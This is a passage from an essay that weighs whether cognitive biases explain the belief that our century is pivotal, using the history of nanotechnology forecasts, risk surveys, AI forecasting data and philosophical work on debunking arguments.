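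Meanwhile, the chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, had turned against the idea. He and another chemist, George Whitesides, wrote articles for the September 2001 issue of *Scientific American*. *The End of the World*, a reading list for computer scientists, recommends the articles for their reasons not to expect grey goo. Smalley argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, he wrote, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go.

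Drexler replied in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. The mechanical arm he proposed would hold one reactive molecule and press it into place, and enzymes already guide reactions without fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, where nobody could make steel or silicon chips. Drexler said his machines would need neither water nor enzymes. The exchange, published in *Chemical & Engineering News* that December, ended with Smalley accusing Drexler of frightening children with a monster that could never exist. Neither man had an experiment that could settle the dispute. Drexler later wrote that Smalley had refuted only absurd ideas from the popular press, but he was judging a debate he had taken part in.

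In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper called "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, called the fear of grey goo "overactive" in its press release, *Institute of Physics Publishes Article on Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004). *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported that Drexler now admitted that large-scale molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines. He had reached that conclusion by 1992, when his technical book *Nanosystems* described desktop factories that would be simpler and more efficient. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler called grey goo "an obsolete distraction" but said that advanced nanotechnologies raised serious concerns. He complained that one newspaper had quoted him as saying there was nothing to fear, and two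 sentences later as warning of powerful weapons that did not replicate.

The last of these documents, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), reports participants' median estimates of the chance of various disasters before 2100. The survey was taken at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
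|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

Participants thought nanotechnology weapons were as likely as AI to end humanity, and more likely to kill a million people. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from all causes was 19 per cent.

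### Which forecasts failed

| Forecast | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler (1992): large-scale applications "would not be surprising" | 2007 | None |
| Joy (2000): molecular electronics enormously profitable | 2010 | Did not happen |
| Yudkowsky (1999): nanotechnology "no later than 2010" | 2010 | Did not happen |
| Joy (2000): breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely" | 2020 | Did not happen |
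| Conference participants (2008): 5% chance of extinction from nanotechnology weapons | 2100 | Open |
| Conference participants (2008): 0.5% chance of extinction from a nanotechnology accident | 2100 | Open |

Yudkowsky made his forecast in an essay he wrote at about 20. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* quotes the essay as an example of overconfidence. His forecast was the boldest of the four whose dates have passed. He thought deliberate misuse a "virtual certainty" and guessed that the choice between superintelligence and extinction would "be settled now". Drexler's forecast was the weakest because he said only that the event would not be surprising, which does not mean he expected it.

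The failures are also less independent than they look. Joy got his picture of assemblers from Drexler's books, and Yudkowsky mentioned Drexler's estimate, which Yudkowsky believed was 2013, just before giving an earlier date himself. If all three relied on Drexler's view of how quickly chemistry would advance, their failures reflect a single shared mistake.

Later rankings put nanotechnology much lower. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), which uses a newer name for Drexler's idea, found little consensus on whether it was feasible or when, if ever, anyone would develop it. The foundation's staff had spoken to Drexler and to Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in ten from AI and one in 30 from engineered pandemics. He gave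 no separate figure for nanotechnology, but included it among several other man-made risks that he put at one in 50 altogether.

In 2022 the careers charity 80,000 Hours published *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a problem profile based largely on work by the researcher Ben Snodin and on Open Philanthropy's report. It says that the risks might be significant but that few people are investing in the technology, which makes the problem less urgent. It also says there would very likely be warning signs before the technology arrived, such as companies forming to develop it. These are reasons to work on something else for now, but someone could accept both and still think that assemblers would be extremely dangerous if anyone built them.

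### Looking for salience

Grey goo did not top people's lists of dangers even though it was vivid, so vividness alone cannot explain what they feared. A paper in the Foresight Institute's archives calls it perhaps the "best-known danger" of molecular nanotechnology. According to the University of Toronto Magazine, Michael Crichton used the idea in his 2002 novel *Prey*, in which swarms of tiny robots attack people. Bostrom ranked grey goo sixth that same year, and the conference participants thought that a nanotechnology accident was only a tenth as likely as nanotechnology weapons to cause extinction.

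Grey goo might still have raised their estimates indirectly by drawing attention to nanotechnology. People who first heard of the subject through a frightening story might then have looked for more realistic dangers and found some. One could test this by comparing their estimates with those of people who knew the chemistry but had never heard of grey goo, but the 2008 survey has no such comparison.

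Sandberg and Bostrom warned that two biases had probably affected the answers: the availability heuristic and unpacking bias, the tendency to think something more likely when a question divides it into parts. They had asked about nanotechnology in two parts, weapons and accidents, but about AI in only one. The conference programme also included a talk on molecular manufacturing by Phoenix and a colleague, and the headline of Reason's report from the conference, *The End of Humanity*, included nanotechnology alongside nuclear weapons and AI. Participants would have had little trouble thinking of examples of nanotechnology risks. Examples involving AI and nuclear weapons would have come to mind easily too, yet participants thought nanotechnology weapons five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

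Joy's essay comes closest to showing the effect of availability. Physicists had convinced him around 1990 that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. Then, in the summer of 1999, one of them told him that molecular electronics had become practical, and this "radically changed" his opinion. But molecular electronics uses single molecules as parts of circuits, and a molecular switch can't build a copy of itself, so the news removed one reason for doubt and left most of the others. When he then reread *Engines of Creation*, he was dismayed by how little he had remembered of its long section on dangers. His earlier optimism may have depended on what he could recall as much as his later fear did. But people should change their minds when they hear relevant news, and the essay doesn't give enough detail to judge how much this news should have changed his.

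### Looking for confirmation bias

Critics had published their objections by 1990, when the Whole Earth Review printed an attack on the "Cult of Nanotechnology", accusing its members of imagining that atoms could be handled like parts of a model. People who worried about assemblers in 2000 could therefore have read these objections. Showing confirmation bias would require evidence that they judged the objections more harshly than arguments that assemblers were possible.

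Yudkowsky's 1999 essay contains some evidence of this kind. He listed recent advances, remarked that the good news "just keeps on piling up", and called the artificial atom the "surest sign that nanotech is just around the corner". According to Reason, an artificial atom was a space inside a crystal in which physicists could trap a chosen number of electrons. The experiment was impressive but did little to help anyone build a robot arm that could copy itself. Like the people in Wason's experiment, Yudkowsky was collecting examples that fitted his guess. However, *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* describes its own examples as cherry-picked, and the boldest essay of one young man isn't representative of the whole field.

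Bostrom's list is harder to interpret. He writes that mature nanotechnology "will enable" tiny robots that feed on organic matter, and his section on them doesn't discuss whether such robots are possible. That could be a sign of bias, or he could have been relying on Drexler's technical work for the chemistry, since a philosopher writing about ten different dangers has to rely on other people's expertise. Smalley's article came out in the same year as the first version of Bostrom's paper, so Bostrom may not have seen it in time.

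Some of the best-known figures accepted unwelcome arguments. Joy believed the physicists for about a decade. Drexler gave up the self-replicating assembler, the most famous part of his proposal, when he found a simpler design. He still believed in molecular manufacturing, though, and his later letter suggests that he judged evidence about it generously. He quoted a committee of the US National Research Council, which reported in 2006 that the performance of such systems could be "calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and presented this as a milestone on the return to realism. A sceptic could quote the same words as proof that nobody knew whether the machines would work.

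The sceptics had beliefs and interests to protect as well. In 1993 Smalley had called himself a fan of Drexler and given copies of Drexler's books to the governors of Rice University. He hoped to pick up atoms between two carbon tubes, "like Chinese chopsticks". Eight years later he argued that such tools could never build anything. He may have learned more chemistry in the meantime, but he was also by then a leading advocate of the other kind of nanotechnology, and public fear of tiny robots threatened its reputation. The documents don't establish which explanation is right, and the motives of those who believed in assemblers are equally uncertain.

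### Looking for selection

Selection is the easiest of the three to establish, at least for the 2008 survey. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes, so they were probably more worried about them than most scientists. Sandberg and Bostrom left out people who skipped a question, although some may have skipped it to mean that the risk was zero. They also didn't report how many people had answered.

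However, the participants gave natural pandemics only a 0.05 per cent chance of ending the world, a hundredth of the figure for nanotechnology weapons. General pessimism could raise all the estimates, but it wouldn't explain why nanotechnology shared first place with AI. That would require the conference to have attracted people who were especially worried about nanotechnology, which it may well have done, since advocates of the subject were on the programme.

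Asking chemists and physicists with no interest in catastrophes the same questions would have helped show how much selection mattered. If they had put the extinction risk at 0.01 per cent, selection would look important, although the conference participants might also have given higher estimates because they knew more about weapons and arms races. Selection probably raised the participants' estimates, but without this comparison it is unclear by how much.

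### Explanations that need no bias

A reasonable person could have given the participants' answer in 2008, when nobody had shown that assemblers were impossible and most of the century was still to come. The eighteen years since then have been uneventful, but that does little to refute a forecast of 5 per cent.

The years without an assembler should have lowered the estimated risk of extinction a little. Suppose that in 2008 someone gave assemblers a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, with half of that chance falling before 2026, and a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction if they arrived. Their overall estimate of the risk would have been 5 per cent, the same as the survey's median. Since no assembler had appeared by 2026, the chance of one arriving by 2100 should fall to one in three, and the risk of extinction to about 3.3 per cent, a third lower than before. Someone who now considers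 the risk negligible needs a further reason, such as the lack of progress on the steps that would have to come first.

Neither the National Research Council in 2006 nor Open Philanthropy in 2015 concluded that assemblers could not work. If chemists had proved this, everyone would have been right to stop worrying, and right to have worried until then. Instead, most people seem to have moved on to other work without an answer. That is some evidence against assemblers, because companies would have had strong reasons to build them if their experts had thought it possible. The evidence is weak, partly because, if Drexler is right about the taboo, some researchers avoided the subject for fear of losing money or respect.

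The third explanation is that another danger came to seem nearer. A risk can fall in the rankings without becoming less likely if other risks rise above it. AI was on people's lists from the start. Joy expected that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030, and Bostrom ranked superintelligence fourth. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, the institute that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded in large part out of fear of nanotechnology. Its founders wanted to build a safe superintelligence quickly because they thought nothing else could control nanotechnology. The institute later became known for warning about superintelligence.

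The shift in concern from nanotechnology to AI doesn't by itself show whether people changed their priorities sensibly or followed a fashion. Yudkowsky thought the future would be decided soon when he saw nanotechnology as the main threat, and he still thought so when he saw AI as the main threat. A critic may suspect that people who keep a conclusion after losing one of their main reasons for it were never convinced by those reasons. But someone with two reasons for a belief can lose one and sensibly keep the belief, with less confidence. The suspicion would be stronger if people had started to worry about AI only after giving up on nanotechnology, whereas the documents show both fears together by 2000. The evidence for the two dangers also differs, partly because AI systems exist and assemblers do not. Even so, salience could have drawn people's attention to whatever was in the news.

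### What one case can support

The history of nanotechnology shows that intelligent, well-informed people can expect a world-changing technology within 20 years and be wrong about the date. It also gives some reason to distrust a forecast that depends on several inventions nobody has made, especially when most of the forecasters learned about the subject from the same book. It is much weaker evidence that these people overrated the danger, because nobody knows what would have happened if the technology had worked.

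The expectations about nanotechnology also can't yet count as a false positive for the hinge claim, because the period that worried Joy and Bostrom, the first part of the 21st century, is not over. If AI decides the future in the next few decades, they will have been right about the time and partly wrong about the reason. Their mistake about assemblers is evidence about how well people judge a new technology, which is only one step in judging whether a century is pivotal.

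Another problem is how grey goo gets chosen as an example of exaggerated fear. It has a memorable name, it inspired a bestselling novel, and it is well known that it did not happen, so writers think of it almost at once, just as Tversky and Kahneman's volunteers thought of words beginning with K. Warnings that proved correct or were largely forgotten come to mind less easily. If critics choose their examples this way, their evidence that other people rely on the availability heuristic is itself a product of that heuristic.

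The 2008 survey offers a fairer sample, though a small one, because it covers forecasts about several dangers, not just nanotechnology, all made at the same time. Participants gave a 60 per cent chance that a natural pandemic would kill at least a million people before 2100. Covid-19 had killed that many by the autumn of 2020, and most specialists think the virus came from animals, which would make the pandemic a natural one.

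## Biases that make a period look less pivotal than it is

Some biases could lead people to underestimate the dangers of their own time or the changes about to come. If these biases are strong enough, they may outweigh the effect of salience and make the present seem less pivotal than it is.

### Dangers without examples

The availability heuristic can make an event seem unlikely because nobody remembers an example of it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, suggests that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction for this reason. Humanity may have come closest to extinction about 75,000 years ago, when the volcano Toba erupted in what is now Indonesia, long before anyone could write about it.

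His evidence is Kates's finding that people on flood plains prepare for nothing worse than the floods they remember, along with research on dams and levees. Dams and levees make floods rarer, but people then take fewer precautions, and each flood does so much more damage that the average yearly damage rises. Some of the extra damage seems to come from people forgetting a danger they no longer see, but some could come from people building on land that was now dry in most years. They may have gained more from using that land than they lost in the floods.

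The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls the mismanagement of rare catastrophes a tragedy of the uncommons. A village that overfishes one year can agree on limits for the next, but nobody gets a second attempt at avoiding extinction. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) argues that this inability to learn from experience is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty is. He also suggests that the public worries more than experts about dangers it has experienced, and less than experts about rare catastrophes. Reversed availability, the tendency to underestimate risks when no examples come to mind, would explain this pattern if experts rely on calculations and everyone else relies on examples. Self-selection would also explain it if the people who become experts on catastrophes were more worried to begin with.

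A lack of examples may not affect how people rank centuries. Nobody can recall a human extinction from the 17th century or picture one in the 24th, so people may underestimate the risk in every century equally. They would underestimate the present risk most if the risk has risen recently and they still judge it by humanity's long record of survival before nuclear weapons. Defenders of the time-of-perils view believe the risk has risen, so they have reason to think this bias matters, but they can't use the bias as evidence for their view.

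### Scope neglect

Scope neglect is the tendency to respond similarly to a problem regardless of its size. In the best-known study, Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much extra tax they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group read that 2,000 birds drowned each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers, as Yudkowsky reports them, were $80, $78 and $88.

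Each group saw only one of the numbers, and few people know whether 20,000 is a lot of migrating birds. The answers may therefore reflect how hard it is to judge an unfamiliar number in isolation. Kahneman and two colleagues suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and decide what to pay largely by how that image makes them feel. Similarly, when researchers described a risk of death from drinking water as 600 times greater, people were willing to pay only four times as much to remove it.

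How influential a century is depends on how much good is at stake, so scope neglect could make a pivotal century look more ordinary than it is. A decision that affects trillions of future people may feel only slightly more important than one that affects a single country. But scope neglect could also make the hinge claim easier to believe. MacAskill's case against that claim starts from the enormous number of people who may ever live. Someone who reacts to a hundred billion people much as they react to a hundred billion billion will not feel how unlikely it is, before considering any evidence, that we are among the million most influential. The experiments on scope neglect didn't test either prediction, because they measured what people would pay and not what they thought probable.

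### Normalcy bias and the fear of looking alarmed

Normalcy bias is the tendency to interpret signs of danger as part of an ordinary day. Many survivors of the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001 told investigators that they collected their belongings, made telephone calls or talked to colleagues before going to the stairs. Such a delay is not necessarily a mistake, because most alarms are false and people inside a building may know less about the danger than people watching on television.

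The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had more control over what people knew in an experiment they published in the late 1960s. Smoke came into a room from under a door. Of the people who were alone in the room, 75 per cent left to report it. When three people were there, someone reported it only 38 per cent of the time. If each had independently had a 75 per cent chance of reporting it, someone would have done so about 98 per cent of the time. Of the participants who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10 per cent reported it, even though the room became hazy.

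Most people who were alone acted, so the experiment is poor evidence that individuals habitually ignore danger. Being with others made people less likely to act. The psychologist Robert Cialdini, whom Yudkowsky quotes, explains that people who are unsure whether something is an emergency look at how others react. But everyone prefers to appear calm, so they all see calm faces and conclude that nothing is wrong.

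Some participants may have stopped believing there was a danger, while others may have stayed worried but kept quiet to avoid looking foolish. Only the first reaction is a normalcy bias. Fear of sounding alarmist affects what people say more than what they believe, although their silence may then mislead others.

Warning about extinction could be especially risky for a person's reputation. Someone who wrongly predicts the end of humanity will face ridicule, but nobody will be left to criticise someone who wrongly promised that all was well. Anyone who wants to protect their reputation with the general public therefore has a reason to be reassuring. Among people who already fear extinction, the social pressure may work the other way, and a colleague who thinks the danger is small may keep quiet. The smoky-room experiment tested strangers, so it can't show which pressure is stronger among people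 who have spent years working on these risks.

### The end-of-history illusion

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked whether people underestimate how much they will change. More than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 took part, most of them through the website of a French television programme about happiness. In the first study, 7,519 people filled in a short personality questionnaire. The psychologists then asked a random group to answer it again as they would have ten years earlier, and the rest to answer as they expected to in ten years.

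The psychologists compared, for example, how much 30-year-olds expected to change by age 40 with how much 40-year-olds remembered changing since age 30. On average, people expected to change less than those ten years older remembered changing, and the gap was about as large for older participants as for younger ones. Further studies found the same pattern for values and for preferences such as favourite foods and hobbies, though in those studies the gap narrowed with age.

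In the last study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years. Others said they would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform that week.

The psychology writer Christian Jarrett doubted that the illusion was real. In *“The end of history illusion” illusion* (2013), he objected that the study relied on people's memories of themselves instead of data on how much they had changed. If people exaggerate their past changes, their predictions about future change might be accurate.

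Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to check this with data on 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The two results had a correlation of 0.52. In the French sample, people's current personality had a correlation of 0.51 with the personality they remembered and 0.65 with the one they predicted. A higher correlation means less change, so the French participants seemed to remember a realistic amount of change but predict too little.

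However, two tests taken years apart would differ somewhat even if nobody had changed, because people's answers vary a little from day to day. A prediction made minutes after the first questionnaire would contain less of this random variation. The people in the two samples also came from different countries and took different tests. The question about best friends is probably better evidence, since few people forget who their best friend was ten years ago.

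The illusion may also depend on culture. Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, gave a personality questionnaire to 76 students in Britain and 99 in Macau. British students who looked back ten years reported an average change of 1.75 points on a seven-point scale, while those who looked ahead expected 1.05. In Macau the figures were 1.20 and 1.17.

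These students were about 20, so the British ones may have been right that they had changed more since age 10 than they would by age 30. But the students in Macau were about a year younger and expected no slowdown. Guo and Spina found evidence that Chinese participants felt closer to their past selves, and so thought that less had changed.

The illusion could make the present look either more or less pivotal than it is. Quoidbach and colleagues write that people seem to treat the present as a "watershed moment" at which they finally become who they will remain. In *Chronocentrism and the “End of History” Illusion* (2013), the economist Marc Bellemare calls this strong evidence for his view that people are chronocentric and think their generation is "poised on the very cusp of history". But the participants thought that most of their changes were behind them, whereas people on a cusp have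 great changes ahead.

The study did not test whether people think about history as they think about themselves. If they did, they would underestimate how much will change in the next few decades, and so doubt that anything decisive was about to happen. They would also underestimate change in later centuries. Today's values and institutions would then seem likely to last, as Adams thought American institutions would, and the people shaping them now would seem to have great influence over the future.

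Quoidbach and colleagues suggest the illusion might arise because people like themselves as they are, or because they find it hard to imagine how they will change and mistake this difficulty for a sign that change is unlikely. The second explanation is close to MacAskill's point that people can't picture future technologies and institutions. The same failure of imagination could make the next 50 years seem uneventful, and the 5,000 years after that even more so.

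### Forecasts of AI progress

If people underestimate how fast AI is advancing, they may also put value lock-in too far in the future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 per cent of the hard programming problems in a test in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already solved 33 per cent by the time the institute published the results.

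One reader replied that the test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33 per cent meant solving five. No earlier system had solved more than one, but the top four together had solved three different problems. The new system was therefore a smaller advance on what AI could already do than its score suggested.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a later survey of the panel, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists predicted the length of the longest programming task that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, the evaluation organisation METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's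 Mythos model, which was close to both median forecasts with more than seven months of the year left.

Panelists in the same survey also predicted how AI would compare with earlier technologies by 2040, a question closer to the hinge claim. On the scale they used, credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among panelists who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts in the later survey gave an 11 per cent chance of level 10. The upward revisions suggest that panelists now thought their first answers were too low, but 11 per cent of those who answered both times had lowered theirs by more than one level.

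Other forecasters have not shown the same error. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast in a survey about 2025 was about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on public attention to AI. One participant, who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence, was somewhat too optimistic about test scores. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in green technology, and Joy and Yudkowsky expected assemblers far too soon. So people have often underestimated AI, but the record does not show that they underestimate technological change in general.

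### What survivors can observe

People can also underestimate a danger without making any mistake in their reasoning. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, each with a 50 per cent chance of a huge volcanic eruption over a million years, and a 10 per cent chance that its inhabitants survive an eruption if one happens. About 500 planets have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of these. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50, or 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who estimated the danger from this record would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

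*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people underestimate natural risks such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. It concludes that if nobody could survive a certain kind of disaster, its absence from our past should give us no confidence that it is rare. This is a selection effect rather than a cognitive bias, because the survivors count past disasters correctly but can't include the planets where everyone died.

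Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence of safety. Suppose there are another 1,000 planets where such eruptions never happen. After a million years, people remain on all the safe planets and on 550 of the dangerous ones. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of planet they are on should think it about 65 per cent likely that theirs is safe. After ten million years, people remain on only two or three of the dangerous planets, so a survivor can be almost certain that theirs is safe.

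Thomas argues that this effect cancels the one that Ćirković and colleagues describe. If people have one chance in ten of surviving each eruption, they have one chance in a thousand of surviving three, however common eruptions are. Once geologists have counted the eruptions, people's survival gives no further evidence of how often eruptions happen, so a long record is a reliable guide to their frequency.

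The dispute depends on whether people can treat their own existence as evidence. A Martian who had watched Earth from a safe distance could clearly learn something from its survival, and Thomas thinks people on Earth can learn the same thing. Max Tegmark and Bostrom held that they can't, because nobody could observe that their own species had failed to survive. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, they tried to avoid the problem by estimating the risk from when habitable planets formed.

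Even if Ćirković and colleagues are right, their argument may not make the present look more pivotal. It concerns natural dangers, which people in 1600 also faced. If those dangers are greater than we infer from the record, earlier centuries were more dangerous too, and ours stands out less. The correction may also be small compared with other risks. Multiplying Ord's upper limit for natural risk by 5.5 gives about 1 in 180 per century, far below his estimate of 1 in 6 for existential risk from all causes this century.

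### Can the biases cancel out?

The number of biases on each side doesn't determine whether complacency cancels out alarm, because one strong bias can outweigh several weak ones. If three biases each double a person's odds on the hinge claim and a fourth divides them by ten, the odds end up a fifth lower than they would be without bias.

Some biases can also make a period look either more or less pivotal than it is. Yudkowsky cites Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. Seven independent events that are each 90 per cent likely will all happen only 48 per cent of the time. At least one of seven independent events that are each 10 per cent likely will happen 52 per cent of the time. Critics of the hinge claim can therefore argue that people may find a detailed story about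 an AI takeover too plausible, and defenders can reply that the same people may still underestimate the chance of extinction from one cause or another.

Hindsight bias is similar. In a 1975 experiment, students read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. The researchers told some of them that a particular outcome had occurred, and those students thought it had been more predictable than the others did. Yudkowsky argues that this bias leaves people unprepared for surprises, which would make them underestimate present dangers. But if past crises seem to have had only one possible ending, people in the past seem to have had little to decide, and the present looks unusually open by comparison.

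Opposing biases may also affect different people. A voter who has never thought about extinction may underestimate the risk because no examples come to mind, while a researcher who entered the field out of fear may overestimate it. Averaging their estimates would not correct either person's error, and the result would depend on how many voters and researchers took part.

Complacency does not necessarily make a belief in the hinge claim more reliable, either. Suppose people recognise every pivotal period but also mistake 5 per cent of ordinary periods for pivotal ones. If complacency halved both rates, they would recognise 50 per cent of pivotal periods and be wrong about 2.5 per cent of ordinary ones. They would raise fewer false alarms, but the Bayes factor would still be 20, because they would still be 20 times as likely to call a period pivotal if it was pivotal as if it was ordinary.

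Researchers would have to measure the error to find its overall direction. Quoidbach and colleagues studied ten-year changes without waiting ten years by questioning people of different ages at the same time. This method doesn't work for history, because everyone alive is living in the same year. Researchers could instead choose questions from many fields in advance, ask people now how much the world will change by 2036, and then check the answers. Repeating this for several decades would show whether people usually expect too much change or too little, though it would not directly measure how influential they were.

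An experiment could test the effect on belief in the hinge claim itself much sooner. Researchers could give all participants the same arguments but randomly vary whether they first encountered a vivid description of a catastrophe, whether they were told how many people might ever live, and whether other people in the room seemed unconcerned. Researchers could then compare how much each change, alone or in combination, raised or lowered the probability that participants gave to the claim, although they would still not know which group's answer was closest to the truth. The participants would have to include people who study extinction, because students might react quite differently from specialists who have heard the arguments many times.

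## Whether pointing to a bias undermines a belief

Suppose researchers ran such an experiment and found that a vivid description of a catastrophe made people much more likely to accept the hinge claim. Critics would still need an argument to get from that finding to the conclusion that believers should be less confident. The usual one is a debunking argument, which aims to show that a belief has no support because whatever produced it would have produced it whether or not it was true. For the hinge claim, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

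1. People tend to judge their own time pivotal whether or not it is.
2. Our judgement that the present is pivotal comes from that tendency.
3. A judgement that comes from such a tendency is no evidence that the present is pivotal.
4. We have no other evidence strong enough to support the claim.
5. So our confidence in the claim should return to where it would be without that judgement.

### Whether the tendency exists and explains the belief

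The evidence for the first premise is mixed. Most people in surveys about the end of the world did not expect it soon, and some biases make people underrate their own period. Defenders of the hinge claim can also point to the diplomatic cables of the 1970s, because the cables with the very highest scores were mostly about major events. If people call their own time pivotal more often when it is, their judgement is some evidence that it is pivotal.

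Critics can reply that the tendency need not affect everyone. Ordinary periods are presumably much more common than pivotal ones, so it is enough if many people in ordinary periods would make the same judgement. This reasonably defends the first premise but weakens the third. If people are even somewhat better than chance at recognising pivotal periods, their judgement is still weak evidence.

The second premise is harder to establish, because a person can share a common tendency and still believe something for another reason. Parents tend to think their children are talented, but a mother whose daughter has just won a national piano competition may be basing her belief on the result. Sagan admitted that people in every epoch tend to see their own time as pivotal, but he based his own view on the recent invention of weapons that could destroy humanity. However, the mother would probably have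 thought her daughter talented anyway, and she can't tell by introspection how much of her confidence comes from the competition.

An example in *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) supports the critics. In an experiment, you watch a short video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill old people. You conclude that they do and get your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters later tell you that half the volunteers saw a video with hidden cues that made them read the data as favourable, but they can't tell you which half you were in. You may have judged the data well, but a 50 per cent chance that you didn't is a good reason to be less confident.

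Critics of the hinge claim therefore have to show that a bias is reasonably likely to have produced a person's belief, but they don't have to prove that it did. Vavova points out that the experimenter could conceivably have seen hidden cues too, but needn't worry because she has no evidence that she did. A critic who only lists biases that might have affected believers leaves those believers in the experimenter's position. Nobody has a figure, such as 50 per cent, for how likely it is that salience affected them.

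### A red lamp and a shortage of oxygen

The American philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways in which new information can defeat a reason for believing something. Suppose a wall looks red to you. If the decorator tells you that he painted it white, you have a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the belief is false. If you learn instead that a red lamp is shining on the wall, you have an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to stop relying on how the wall looks. A white wall and a red wall would both look red in that light, so the lamp doesn't show that the wall isn't red. You should go back to whatever you thought before you looked.

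Evidence of bias usually weakens the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. If salience makes almost every period seem pivotal, the fact that ours seems pivotal doesn't help show whether it is. Concluding that our time is probably not pivotal requires a separate reason. MacAskill and deBoer each give one that doesn't depend on psychology. MacAskill cites the enormous number of people who may ever live, and deBoer cites the small part of human history that one lifetime covers.

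The lamp comparison doesn't fit every kind of bias perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* contrasts it with the case of Aisha, a pilot who works out that she has enough fuel. She then learns that she may be short of oxygen, which can impair people's reasoning without their noticing. Someone who learns about the lamp can still think they reacted sensibly to what they saw, but Aisha has to doubt whether she judged her evidence correctly, and even whether it ever supported her conclusion.

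A vague sense of living in special times is like the look of the wall. A long argument about AI is more like Aisha's calculation, because a bias may have made each step seem more convincing than it was. Aisha can radio her figures to somebody on the ground, who can do the sum properly even if she can't. People who make the hinge claim can also ask others who don't share their motives to check their reasoning, but everyone they ask will live in the present too, and may share any bias that comes from that.

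### The genetic fallacy

Defenders may object that the third premise commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. The German chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake that seized its own tail. A dream is no evidence about chemistry, but chemists accept the ring because it explains how benzene behaves, so rejecting it because of the dream would be a mistake.

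It is a fallacy to argue that people have always thought they lived at the hinge of history, so we don't, or to answer an argument about AI by discussing the personalities of the people making the argument. But somebody's biases are relevant when their judgement is the only evidence. *Fallacies of relevance*, a chapter in an online textbook, gives the example of a lawyer who brings up a witness's past. This isn't a fallacy, because the jury has to decide whether to believe the witness, whereas people can assess an argument on its merits without knowing anything about the person who made it.

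Much of the case for the hinge claim combines argument with testimony. For example, a researcher might estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of four events. Readers can check the multiplication, but the probabilities are her own judgements. Insofar as readers take those figures on trust, they have good reason to ask whether she is biased.

They should ask the same about people who disagree with her. *Debunking Biased Thinkers* (Ballantyne 2015) describes how the philosopher Hilary Putnam kept his political views despite a disagreement with his colleague Robert Nozick, partly because he regarded Nozick as biased. Discounting someone's opinion this way can be reasonable, but it also lets people ignore everyone who disagrees with them. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters could have dismissed the experts as a self-selected group of worriers,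 and the experts could have dismissed the superforecasters as too anxious about their reputations. Neither group would then have changed its views, and in fact neither changed them much.

### Whether other evidence remains

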